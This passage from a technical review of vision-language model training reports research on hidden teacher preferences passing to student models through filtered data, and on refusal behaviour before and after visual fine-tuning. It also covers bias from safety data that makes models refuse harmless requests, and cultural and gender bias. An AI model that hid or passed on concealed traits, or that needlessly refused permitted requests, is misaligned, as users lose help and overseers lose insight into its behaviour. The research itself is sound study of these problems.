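Qwen3-VL-8B also processes the prompts for an image generator, Qwen-Image. Amjith and colleagues replaced it with a student and left the rest of the generator unchanged. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Across the six combinations of animal and prompt in their main results, the increases ranged from 4.2 to 9.4 points. Each figure comes from a single prompt, so the average over many prompts could be smaller. Colours, patterns and art styles appeared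 at most 0.8 points more often.

This difference seems to come from how the generator uses the prompt. The student adds a roughly constant vector to every token, similar to the shift that Blank and colleagues found in text models. In "A dress.", the colour depends mainly on the vector for "dress", so a small change to every token has little effect on it. Which animal the generator draws depends more on the whole prompt. When Amjith and colleagues added the change caused by writing "crimson" in the prompt to the noun alone, the generator produced the colour, but adding it to every token produced little of the colour.

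They also trained students of teachers that hated a trait. For owls and crimson, unrelated images shifted towards the trait by similar amounts whether the teacher loved it, hated it or only thought about it. Students of a cat-hating teacher also made the generator draw more cats, but the effect was weaker than for students of a cat-loving teacher. The share of cats rose by 7.8 versus 16.5 points on prompts about a loved animal, and by 15.1 versus 25.2 points on prompts about a hated animal.

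In text, the result depended on the trait. Students of the cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. But students of a crimson-hating teacher named crimson as their favourite colour only 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of the crimson-loving teacher. If social biases behaved like the cat results, a teacher hostile to a group might lead a student to depict that group more often, but Amjith and colleagues did not test this.

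Reading the numbers would not reveal any of these traits, but inspecting the student's weights might. Amjith and colleagues scored 12,688 English words by how strongly the student's weight changes pointed towards each one. The trait ranked in the top ten for all 30 animal and colour students whose teachers loved it, and first for 24. It never ranked in the top ten for 19 students whose teachers hated it. Their highest-ranked words were negative ones such as "coward", so some of the teachers' dislike had reached the weights even though it did not affect the image shift.

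### Teacher and student usually need the same base

Subliminal learning through numbers has depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Both vision-language studies used a shared base throughout. In text models, Feng, Springer and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, and the Llama student in only a few percent. Before training, the Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers, so some transfer between model families is possible, but it is weak.

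These results therefore do not show that GPT-4V passed hidden traits to the unrelated open models trained on its captions. Those models could copy its visible style and mistakes, but that is a different process. The condition that teacher and student share a base model is met when developers train a model on the outputs of a prompted or fine-tuned copy of itself, as they might with ReflectCAP's captions.

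The amount of data a student needs to pick up the preference also depends on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues found that students with larger LoRA matrices needed more data, and students with all their weights updated needed the most. With 500,000 lists, even a fully fine-tuned student acquired a strong preference. A dataset that seems harmless in a small test could therefore pass on a preference in a larger run.

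The teacher's full probabilities may also pass on more of its hidden traits than its sampled answers do, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). Amjith and colleagues suggest that if a student learns from these probabilities, the teacher's likes or dislikes might reach the student's images as well.

### A visible habit: solutions that never end

A student can also acquire a teacher's habits from feedback on its own answers. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a solution, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that solution. Training then reduces the divergence between the two models, averaged over the tokens:

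$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,v,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The student benefits from getting feedback in the situations it actually reaches, including after its own mistakes. But nobody filters the teacher's feedback, and the teacher may perform poorly in those situations.

*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with SFT on the teacher's correct solutions. The teacher was Qwen3-VL-8B and the student was the 2-billion-parameter version. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, the teacher reached a final answer within the 1,536-token limit only 78% of the time. The table shows the students' results on 500 test problems after training on up to 900 problems.

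| Training | Solutions finished | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 36.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 63% | 40.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's correct solutions | 76% | 48.1% |
| The same SFT, then on-policy distillation | 62% | 42.2% |

Problems that only one of the two methods finished account for 6.6 points of the 7.9-point accuracy gap between SFT and on-policy distillation. Raising the token limit to 4,096 did not close the gap. The SFT students' unfinished solutions fell from 120 to 50, but the on-policy students' fell only from 186 to 168, so most of the on-policy students' unfinished solutions were not just a little too long. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the teacher finished 99% of its solutions, and on-policy distillation did about as well as SFT.

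The first two rows of the table make it less clear that the student inherits the teacher's behaviour, as the paper's title says. The student already left 35% of its solutions unfinished before training, so on-policy distillation mostly failed to fix an existing problem. The student also finished fewer solutions than the teacher. The last row is stronger evidence of harm, because the student in that row had learned to finish more often and the teacher's feedback undid the improvement.

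Yang and colleagues then had the teacher continue the students' unfinished solutions. Given 512 more tokens from the point where an on-policy student had run out, the teacher reached an answer only 3% of the time. It gave the end marker a probability below 0.001 throughout the unfinished solutions, compared with about 0.98 where a finished solution stopped, so its feedback does little to train the student to stop.

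This does not settle the cause. The on-policy students finished 20% of the problems that the teacher left unfinished and 75% of the rest, but both models could fail independently on hard problems. Yang and colleagues also tried using only finished solutions for feedback, giving each solution equal weight, and reversing the KL divergence, but none of these changes helped. Prompting the teacher to finish did not clearly help it recover from unfinished solutions, and giving it the correct answer made it finish less often. A better test, which nobody has yet done, would be to train a teacher to complete these unfinished solutions and see whether its students improve.

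### What filtering removes

Yang and colleagues also changed the filter for SFT. Training on every solution from the teacher, finished or not, lowered the student's completion rate from 76% to 69%. Keeping all solutions with a final answer, right or wrong, raised it to 74%, and the student's accuracy was within a point of that of the version trained only on correct solutions. Most of the filter's benefit seems to come from removing unfinished solutions, although the filtered sets also differed in size and in the problems they covered.

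The correctness filter kept solutions to only 55% of the training problems, mostly ones within the teacher's ability, so hard problems were underrepresented. The SFT students still finished 45% of the test problems that the teacher did not finish, compared with 35% for the untrained student, so they had learned to finish hard problems more often too.

Filtering works less well when a trait is not confined to particular answers. Hatami and colleagues removed every wrong count and checked for animal names, but the student still picked up the panda preference from the remaining numbers. Traits can also survive filtering in ordinary written answers, even between unrelated models. In Conmy's *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026), a Llama model was trained on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 20,000 general prompts. Qwen denies many documented facts about politically sensitive subjects in China.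 A filter found only four answers on such subjects, and with those removed, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts, up from 1% before training.

Shared starting weights cannot explain that result. Faint clues in the text are a more likely explanation. Feng, Springer and colleagues studied a teacher prompted to love Catholicism, using answers that an earlier filter had passed as clean. About one in 200 of these answers contained words such as "grace" and "reverence". When they generated new answers and filtered them with a stronger model, students trained on the new answers named Catholicism about half as often, though this comes from a single training run.

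Replacing a teacher's answers with another model's can remove a habit that persists when the answers are simply deleted. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes a Gemini student that learned from a Gemini teacher to doubt that the year was 2026. Deleting the 7% of prompts whose answers mentioned a date barely changed this habit, but replacing those answers with other models' removed it. Conmy added 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model, and the student's denial rate fell to about 5%. With Qwen's own answers to the same questions, the rate rose to 48%.

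After deletion, the student generalizes from the teacher's remaining answers to the missing prompts, while replacement trains it directly on how to respond to them. These experiments used text models, but LRV-Instruction countered the tendency to answer "yes" in a similar way, by adding examples where the correct answer is "no".

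## LLaVA and VLGuard: image instruction data and the refusal of harmful requests

Early vision-language models said "yes" too often because their training data had too few "no" answers. Similarly, too few refusals in the data can make these models less safe. Most of them start from a language model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Visual fine-tuning then changes that language model's weights, usually with examples in which every request gets a helpful answer. Nearly all of LLaVA's examples were like this, including those that text-only GPT-4 wrote from captions.

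Each of these examples makes a compliant answer more probable, which leaves less probability for an answer that begins "I'm sorry", even though none of them contains an instruction to stop refusing. Unless the model keeps harmless and harmful requests completely separate, it will become less likely to refuse either.

### Refusals before and after visual fine-tuning

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared vision-language models with the language models inside them on the same text-only questions. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 harmful questions and 250 safe ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. They counted a question as answered if the output contained no phrase from a list of standard refusals. The table shows the share of questions answered by two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and by Vicuna, the language model it started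 from. The last two rows are retrained versions of LLaVA-1.5.

| Model | Harmful, 7B | Safe, 7B | Harmful, 13B | Safe, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 9.5% | 74.0% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.5% | 91.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| Without flagged training items | 22.5% | 83.1% | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| With VLGuard mixed in | 4.0% | 82.4% | 0.5% | 84.0% |

After visual fine-tuning, the models answered more questions, both harmful and safe. For the smaller model, the odds of refusing a harmful question fell from 9.5 to 1 to 2.8 to 1, a factor of 3.4, and the odds of refusing a safe question fell by a factor of 3.6. For the larger model, both odds fell by a factor of 1.9. This is roughly consistent with fine-tuning making the models less ready to refuse without changing how well they could tell harmful questions from safe ones. The same kind of shift occurred with the murky dog photograph, where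 the mix of training answers changed the starting odds.

MiniGPT-v2, which started from Llama-2 Chat, fits the pattern less well. Its odds of refusing fell by a factor of 6.4 on harmful questions and 3.7 on safe ones, so it may also have become worse at telling the two apart.

### Harmful examples or missing refusals?

Zong and colleagues also found harmful material in LLaVA-1.5's training data, a more obvious possible cause of the model's weakened refusals. They ran Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on the data, and it flagged 247 items, including explicit sexual material, insults about religions and references to drug abuse. The classifier probably missed others, but the flagged items make up only about one in 2,700 of the 665,000 examples.

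When Zong and colleagues removed these items and retrained, the models answered fewer harmful questions but still more than Vicuna had. Removal reversed 4 points of the 17-point increase for the 7B model and 3.5 of the 4.5 points for the 13B model, though those 3.5 points represent only seven questions. The flagged items seemed to increase harmful answers more under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. On another set of harmful instructions, the 7B model answered 10.6% after LoRA and 6.5% after full fine-tuning, but about 6% with either method once the items were removed.

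Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered more thoroughly. They removed every LLaVA example whose text or image a classifier flagged, then trained Llama-2 Chat on the rest. Its rate of harmful answers to text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and it gave harmful answers to 96.2% of harmful requests with images. Its refusals of XSTest's safe questions fell from 68% to 19.6%, while its general language abilities hardly changed. (Zong and colleagues' figures imply that the same language model refused only 32% of these questions, so the levels depend heavily on the setup.)

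Harmful examples therefore explain at most part of the loss of refusal behaviour. This doesn't prove that missing refusals explain the rest, since filtering cannot add refusals to the data. It may even remove some, because a classifier can flag an example for its harmful question even when the answer is a refusal. A better test is to add refusals to the data and see whether the model starts refusing harmful requests again.

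### VLGuard: adding refusals

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard to train models to refuse harmful requests. They took 2,000 training images from existing datasets, including hateful memes, misleading advertisements and photographs that raise privacy concerns. For each of the 977 harmful images, GPT-4V wrote one instruction and a refusal explaining what was wrong. For each of the 1,023 harmless images, it wrote a safe instruction with a helpful answer and a harmful instruction with a refusal. About two thirds of the roughly 3,000 answers were refusals.

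Developers can mix VLGuard into visual fine-tuning, or fine-tune the model afterwards on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples. Both methods worked well on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On new images from the same sources, the original model answered 87.5% of harmful instructions about harmless images and failed to refuse 72.6% of harmful images. With VLGuard mixed in, both rates fell to 0.9%. On safe instructions, the model's answers beat GPT-4V's 20.8% of the time, up from 18.8%, and human raters had no preference between the old and new models. The mixed version also did better than Vicuna on both the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest.

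Text-only safety data reduced harmful answers to text requests, but the model still answered 85.1% of the harmful instructions about harmless images. A model that learns to refuse harmful text requests may not refuse harmful requests about images if its training data contain no refusals involving images.

### Refusals attached to harmless questions

VLGuard adds harmful images, harmful requests, explanations and refusals together. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) changed these one at a time in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, adding 5,000 ordinary examples in most versions. They also made a dataset with no harmful content by replacing one answer in each of 2,000 examples from a medical dataset with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request".

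The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The harmful requests with images come from a benchmark called MM-SafetyBench, and the text questions are XSTest's.

| Added training data | Harmful requests with images, answered | Harmful text questions, refused | Safe text questions, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| VLGuard | 0.2% | 96.5% | 77.2% |
| VLGuard with unrelated harmless images | 0.2% | 93.0% | 79.2% |
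| VLGuard with refusals that give no reason | 0.1% | 99.0% | 70.8% |
| VLGuard without its safe instructions | 0.2% | 96.0% | 76.8% |
| VLGuard without ordinary examples | 0.1% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Refusals of harmless medical questions | 5.6% | 82.0% | 90.4% |

Replacing VLGuard's images with unrelated ones, removing the reasons or dropping the safe instructions made little difference to how the models responded to harmful requests with images. The one clear exception among the four models tested was a version of LLaVA built on Llama 3. After training with unrelated images, it still answered 38.4% of requests in a second image benchmark, FigStep, compared with none after training on the normal VLGuard.

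The medical refusals worked almost as well as VLGuard on requests with images. Wang and colleagues argue that the model had learned to comply with anything that came with a picture, and had not forgotten which requests were harmful. If the medical refusals had taught it to refuse at random, it would have refused about 29% of all requests, the share of refusals in its training data. Instead it refused more than 94% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of questions from LLaVA's own data. This fits the equal drop in refusal odds in Zong and colleagues' results.

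Another explanation is that the model learned to refuse unfamiliar pictures. Every medical example contained a refusal, while the ordinary examples came from LLaVA's usual data. On MMInstruct, a different set of harmless image questions, the model refused 11.6%, compared with 1% after training on VLGuard. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the many requests for image descriptions in the medical data. Attaching the refusals to randomly chosen LLaVA examples instead would help show whether unfamiliar pictures played a part.

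Harmful requests in the training data do seem to matter for text questions, where the medical refusals helped much less than VLGuard. They matter even more when refusals are rare. Wang and colleagues added medical refusals to LLaVA's full instruction tuning, in an amount equal to 2% of the original data. The model still answered 58.9% of the requests in MM-SafetyBench and 99.4% of those in FigStep, and raising the share to 5% did not help. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, VLGuard was only 0.3% of the mix, but it cut the share of FigStep requests the model answered from 90.4% to zero.

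This is probably because the model can lower its SFT loss on VLGuard's refusals by distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones, so even a few examples teach it a useful rule. The medical refusals are unrelated to harm, so they can only make the model more likely to refuse in general or for certain kinds of picture, which takes a larger share of the data. The effect of refusals therefore depends on both their proportion in the data and whether the requests they answer are actually harmful.

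### When safety data cause too many refusals

Fine-tuning data with a large share of refusals can also make a model reject safe requests. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on VLGuard alone, it went from answering 91.2% of XSTest's safe questions to answering 41.6%. Its average on ordinary vision-language benchmarks did not fall, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples raised the XSTest figure to 80.8%, and 5,000 text-only examples worked equally well.

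Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Llama-2 Chat. When they mixed VLGuard into the visual tuning, the model refused 21.2% of safe questions but gave harmful answers to 44.8% of harmful text requests. Training on VLGuard after the visual tuning cut the harmful answers to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of safe questions, slightly more than the original language model. Preference training can also make a model refuse more safe questions. DPO on a multimodal safety dataset, SPA-VL, reduced another model's harmful answers to requests with images from 95.4% to 14.0% but raised its refusals of safe questions from 14.4% to 42.0%.

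VLGuard can also teach a model to refuse questions because of their opening words, whatever they ask or the image shows. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that these words partly predict whether the dataset's answer is a refusal. For example, "Share" begins only harmful requests in VLGuard.

With VLGuard mixed into its training, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 4.5% of the safe questions in VLGuard's test set. When Chen and colleagues reworded these questions to begin with "Share", it refused 91.8%, while the original LLaVA refused 0.4% with either wording. The VLGuard-trained model also refused 68.7% of safe questions from SPA-VL without any rewording, compared with 14.7% for the original. A safety dataset's own test questions can therefore make over-refusal look much rarer than it is, because they are worded like the training data.

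Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which trains the model to avoid harmful responses without giving it refusals to imitate. One version lowered the refusal rate on the reworded safe questions to 7.6%. But it gave irrelevant answers to 94% of harmful requests, and a user would probably find a clear refusal more useful.

### Results on newer models

Fine-tuning on VLGuard can still cause over-refusal in newer models. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Qwen3-VL reasoning models on it. On MOSSBench, a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the refusal rate rose from 27% to 98% for the 4B model and from 21% to 95% for the 8B model. The 8B model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 78.0 to 16.9.

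That is a harsh test of VLGuard, though, because Rong and colleagues do not mention adding the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues had found necessary. They blame part of the drop on the models no longer using the required answer format. This is plausible, since the 8B model scored 19.2 on POPE's yes-or-no questions, where always answering "yes" would score about 50.

The paper's own method uses reinforcement learning on 3,000 examples, some of them from VLGuard. Before responding, the model labels the image, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe. It is rewarded for labeling correctly, refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones, so needless refusals reduce its reward. The 8B model's average score on three safety tests rose from 89.3 to 99.0, while its refusal rate on MOSSBench stayed at about 20%. This suggests that much of the over-refusal comes from how developers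 train on safety data, not only from the examples.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, found that refusals are also usually missing from the training that teaches models to answer by marking a point or drawing a box on an image, a skill many models now have. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of one set of harmful requests when asked for text, but only 9.7% when asked for a box. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93.6% when asked for text and 74.1% when asked for a box.

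When Shayegani and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on refusals of harmful text questions and ordinary box-drawing examples, it refused more of the harmful text requests but only 1.8% of the harmful requests for boxes. Adding refusals of box requests raised that to 96.5%, even though refusals were a small part of the mix. The harmless examples also had to match the format of the requests. Without harmless text questions in the safety data, refusals on MOSSBench rose to 55.0%, compared with 24.7% for the full mix and 15.3% before training. With no harmless counterexamples at all, the model refused every harmless box request in a test about social bias.

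Some situations call for a warning followed by help, rather than a refusal or a plain answer. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 195 everyday conversations in which an earlier step makes a later one risky, such as cutting tomatoes on a board that has held raw chicken. A good assistant would say to wash the board first and then help with the salad. Training on VLGuard, which mostly teaches models either to answer or to refuse, made two Qwen3-VL-8B models worse at this. For one model, the share of conversations in which it was helpful fell from 3.9% to 0.3%, and the share it handled safely fell from 2.9% to 1.9%. For the other, the helpful share fell from 8.4% to 0.3% and the safe share from 6.2% to 1.2%.

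The untuned models were already poor at this task, so these drops amount to between 2 and 16 of the 195 conversations. The much stronger GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each handled about 92.5% of the conversations safely and were helpful in 94.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge and could have favoured its own answers, but GPT-6 Sol's nearly identical scores suggest that a model can be safe in these situations without becoming less helpful.

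## mLLaVA and Pangea: languages, cultures and gender in the training mix

A researcher can see what visual fine-tuning does to refusals by comparing a vision-language model with the language model it was built on. It is harder to tell at which stage a model learned to handle Western pictures better than East Asian ones, or to associate nursing with women. The pretraining text, the vision encoder and the fine-tuning data can all contain the same imbalance, so finding it in the fine-tuning data does not prove that fine-tuning caused the behaviour. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one stage and keep the others fixed.

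### Measuring Western bias

Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, measured Western bias as a ratio:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{score on Western examples}}{\text{score on East Asian examples}}$$

A model that does equally well on both has a ratio of 1. They used three tasks:

- *Object identification.* The model names everyday objects in photographs that people around the world took and labelled.
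- *Question answering.* The model answers multiple-choice questions about pictures from different countries.
- *Emotions in art.* The model chooses which of eight emotions a work of art evokes. Most of the art is Western, but the correct answer is the majority view of either English-speaking or Chinese-speaking annotators.

Nearly all of the six existing models tested had ratios above 1. Asking in Chinese instead of English lowered the ratio in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

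### Changing the language model and the image-text data

To look for the cause, Ananthram and colleagues trained their own models, mLLaVA, with LLaVA's recipe and the same vision encoder in each. The language model was either Llama 2, whose pretraining text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, or Baichuan 2, whose pretraining text was a balanced mix of the two languages. Both have 7 billion parameters and were pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens. The image-text data were LLaVA's captions and instructions in English, a machine translation of them into Chinese, or half of each.

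The table shows accuracy on questions about Western pictures and pictures from China, followed by the bias ratios for questions and for art.

| Language model | Image-text data | Prompt | Western pictures | Pictures from China | Ratio, questions | Ratio, art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | English | English | 64.4% | 43.4% | 1.48 | 2.20 |
| Llama 2 | Chinese | Chinese | 51.0% | 34.1% | 1.50 | 1.82 |
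| Baichuan 2 | English | English | 62.0% | 42.8% | 1.45 | 1.98 |
| Baichuan 2 | Chinese | Chinese | 55.5% | 47.6% | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Llama 2 | Both | English | 52.1% | 36.3% | 1.44 | 2.65 |
| Llama 2 | Both | Chinese | 48.5% | 30.5% | 1.59 | 1.40 |
| Baichuan 2 | Both | English | 56.5% | 38.3% | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| Baichuan 2 | Both | Chinese | 51.9% | 43.4% | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With Chinese data and prompts, replacing Llama 2 with Baichuan 2 reduced the ratio for questions from 1.50 to 1.17. Accuracy rose by 13.5 points on pictures from China and by 4.5 points on Western ones. With English data and prompts, the swap barely changed the ratio for questions but lowered the ratio for art from 2.20 to 1.98.

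The language of the image-text data mattered much less. Using both languages instead of one did not significantly change the ratios for questions. For art, it tied the answers more closely to the language of the prompt, and Baichuan 2's ratio rose from 1.98 to 3.39 when the prompt was in English. Ananthram and colleagues conclude that a multilingual image-text dataset cannot replace large amounts of Chinese text in pretraining, and that developers have to address Western bias from the start.

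This conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. The questions about Western and Chinese pictures came from two different benchmarks, so the 1.48 ratio may partly reflect easier questions, and the changes between models are more informative than the ratios. When the test included more countries, the drop from switching to Baichuan 2 (1.29 to 1.16 with Chinese prompts) was not statistically significant. In object identification, the choice of language model made no clear difference, and the ratio stayed between 1.07 and 1.19. The art ratios are unstable because several scores for Chinese-speaking annotators' labels were close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

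Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 had also been through SFT and RLHF before the experiment, and Baichuan 2's developers published few details of this training. Some of the effect that the paper attributes to text pretraining could therefore come from fine-tuning on text.

The experiment also tested a weak form of multilingual fine-tuning, because the Chinese data described the same pictures as the English data and training used LoRA, which left the language model's original weights frozen. The results show that translating LLaVA's data is a poor substitute for pretraining on Chinese text. Fine-tuning on pictures from China with captions by Chinese speakers might work better.

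### Why translation changes the language but not the culture

Translating a dataset's captions doesn't change its pictures. If an English dataset has thousands of pictures of birthday cakes and none of youtiao (Chinese fried dough sticks), a model trained on its Chinese translation learns to describe birthday cakes in Chinese but still sees no youtiao.

In *WAON*, Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) tested this with SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned one version on pictures and captions from Japanese web pages, and another on pictures from English-language data with captions translated into Japanese. The test covered 374 things associated with Japan, such as the Shiba Inu and Tokyo Tower. Accuracy rose from 87.8% to 95.1% with the Japanese data and fell to 76.8% with the translated data.

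These datasets also differed in size and filtering. When Sugiura and colleagues applied the same filter and took 10 million pairs from each, the gap narrowed but remained, with 91.6% for the Japanese data and 85.7% for the translated data. The median concept from the test appeared in 608 captions in the Japanese sample and 67 in the translated one. The translated data improved accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with many pictures associated with Western culture, even though the ImageNet labels were in Japanese.

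So late training can change a model's cultural knowledge if it adds new images and concepts. This is consistent with the mLLaVA results, which came from translated data. But SigLIP 2 does not generate answers, and even the smaller samples were about 13 times the size of LLaVA's image-text data.

*MELLA* (Gao, Fei and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of data in a fine-tuning set for eight languages, including Arabic, Thai and Hungarian. About 2.7 million images are paired with alt-text, the short description attached to an image on a web page, from websites in those languages. Another 4.1 million have detailed descriptions that a model wrote in English and software translated. In one example, a model with good Arabic describes a man's traditional clothing, while a model with cultural knowledge identifies him as Prince Abdullah bin Bandar.

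This example overstates the harm done by translation. The model that wrote the English descriptions had instructions to describe only what was visible and not to infer anyone's identity, so the prince's name would have been missing in any language. Alt-text can supply facts that the picture does not show, and a description limited to visible details leaves them out even if a native speaker writes it.

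### How Pangea's data were made

For *Pangea*, Yue, Song and colleagues (2024) built a larger instruction dataset of 6 million examples in 39 languages, with 40% of the examples in English. One part consists of English instructions and their translations by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The English sources include ALLaVA's GPT-4V answers, which may carry over GPT-4V's weakness on non-Western pictures. Another part comes from existing datasets in languages such as Vietnamese, Japanese and Russian.

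Because translations keep the cultural content of the English originals, the team added 1.5 million examples based on culturally specific pictures:

1. They sampled 10 million web images with alt-text in many languages and removed small, offensive, duplicate or badly matched ones.
2. Llama 3.1 read the alt-text, without seeing the picture, and rated its quality. It also named the subject and the country whose culture the text concerned. The team dropped the roughly 60% of images that it linked to no specific country.
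3. They reduced the number of images on very common subjects, which left about 1 million after they had removed broken links.
4. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each picture in the language of its culture, using the alt-text for names and background. It then wrote up to two questions and answers per picture.

This process adds new cultural content to the data, but a model classifies each image as cultural or not from its alt-text. It would miss a picture of an ordinary Ethiopian kitchen if the alt-text were only "kitchen". In one of the team's examples, the alt-text identifies the head of the Walt Disney Company beside a model of Shanghai Disneyland, which is specific to a place but would teach a model little about Chinese culture.

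### What improved and where gaps stayed

The resulting model, Pangea-7B, averaged 52.8 on image tasks in languages other than English, nearly 11 points above the best open model it was compared with. The table shows results on two tests of cultural understanding, CVQA and MaRVL, and on open-ended conversations in xChatBench. Each cell gives the score in English, then in other languages.

| Test | Pangea-7B | Llama 3.2-11B | GPT-4o |
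|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | 64.4 / 57.2 | 70.2 / 61.4 | 79.1 / 79.4 |
| MaRVL | 87.0 / 79.0 | 64.5 / 58.1 | 81.4 / 82.1 |
| xChatBench | 46.0 / 35.8 | 49.0 / 27.8 | 71.0 / 64.4 |

Pangea did very well on MaRVL but trailed the larger Llama model on CVQA, for which local annotators chose pictures and wrote questions about their own cultures. It also scored 7 points lower on CVQA in other languages than in English, while GPT-4o scored about the same in both.

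These comparisons cannot show how much the cultural pictures helped, because the models differ in much more than their instruction data. Pangea's language model, Qwen2, is strong in many languages. It averaged 54.5 on text-only tests in languages other than English, compared with 38.7 for Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5. Given the mLLaVA results, some of Pangea's advantage over older models probably comes from Qwen2.

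Yue, Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the share of English by training on 500,000 translated examples and changing only the language mix. Performance in other languages was best when 40% of the data was in English, better than with no English, and fell sharply when all of it was. Skills learned in English can carry over to other languages, so matching the training mix to the intended users' languages is not always best.

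In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) added much more cultural data. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to generate questions about people, places, foods and other subjects. They then fine-tuned Pangea on 18 million of these questions, mixed with 5.8 million of its original examples. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 60.3. Much of this gain came from a 15-point rise on MERLIN, a test of recognising named entities that closely resembles the new training data. Without MERLIN, the average gain was 3.3 points. On CVQA, accuracy rose only from 56.9% to 59.1%, while Llama 3.2-11B scored 69.6% in the same evaluation.

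The gains were also uneven across subjects. Accuracy rose from 64.4% to 71.8% on questions about heritage but barely improved on questions about festivals. This is roughly what one would expect, since Wikidata has better information on who designed a temple than on how people behave in it. Nyandwi and colleagues also note that richer countries such as Japan still have more pictures and entities in the new data. Even so, accuracy rose by 15 points in Sinhala, and by an average of 3.3 points in 17 languages that the new data did not cover.

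Other attempts to fix cultural bias through fine-tuning have had mixed results. According to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), fine-tuning on CultureVerse, a dataset covering 188 countries, improved cultural understanding without reducing general ability. But the image generator described in the *Boogu-Image-0.1* report (2026) still tended to draw Western faces, streets and clothing after targeted SFT, even when the prompt was in Chinese. The report attributes this to the pretraining data, although it says their imbalance is hard to quantify.

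### Auditing gender bias in 22 models

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, tested whether models attribute different qualities to men and women. They used 5,000 photographs, balanced by gender, and excluded those that revealed a person's job. They asked 22 open models whether each of 20 personality traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations fitted the person shown. The models could choose "yes", "no" or "unsure", and "unsure" would usually have been the sensible answer.

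For each trait, skill or occupation, they compared the average probability of "yes" for men and for women, and counted a statistically significant difference as bias. A model's score is the share of items with such a difference. This shows how widespread the bias is, but a small difference counts as much as a large one.

The models associated men with construction work and carpentry, and women with nursing and hairdressing, in line with the US labour market. They also linked men with leading and working under pressure, and with being moody and arrogant. Three InternVL2 models showed bias for more than 80% of occupations, while most LLaVA-1.5 models showed it for fewer than 40%.

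The language model may also matter here. LLaVA-1.6 showed bias for 72% of occupations when built on Mistral 7B, but the versions built on Vicuna were among the least biased models in the study.

### Four ways to reduce the bias

Girrbach and colleagues tried four kinds of remedy on five of the models. *Prompt engineering* adds a written reminder not to judge people by their appearance. *Prompt tuning* adds 20 vectors to the prompt and trains only those. *Pruning* removes the parts of the language model that matter more for the bias than for general performance. *Fine-tuning* changes the language model's weights, either directly or through LoRA. Apart from prompt engineering, all the remedies used the same loss:

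$$\mathcal{L}=|p(\text{yes})-0.5|+|p(\text{no})-0.5|$$

The team used half of the traits, skills and occupations for training and the other half for testing. The table shows the average share of test items with bias and the change in score on two general benchmarks.

| Remedy | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – |
| Prompt engineering | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% |
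| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% |
| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% |

Prompt tuning reduced the bias most but left the models unfit for other uses. Girrbach and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning offered the best trade-off, with LoRA as the more cautious version. That is a fair conclusion for traits and skills, but for occupations, a simple reminder in the prompt reduced bias almost as much as LoRA and lowered MME scores less.

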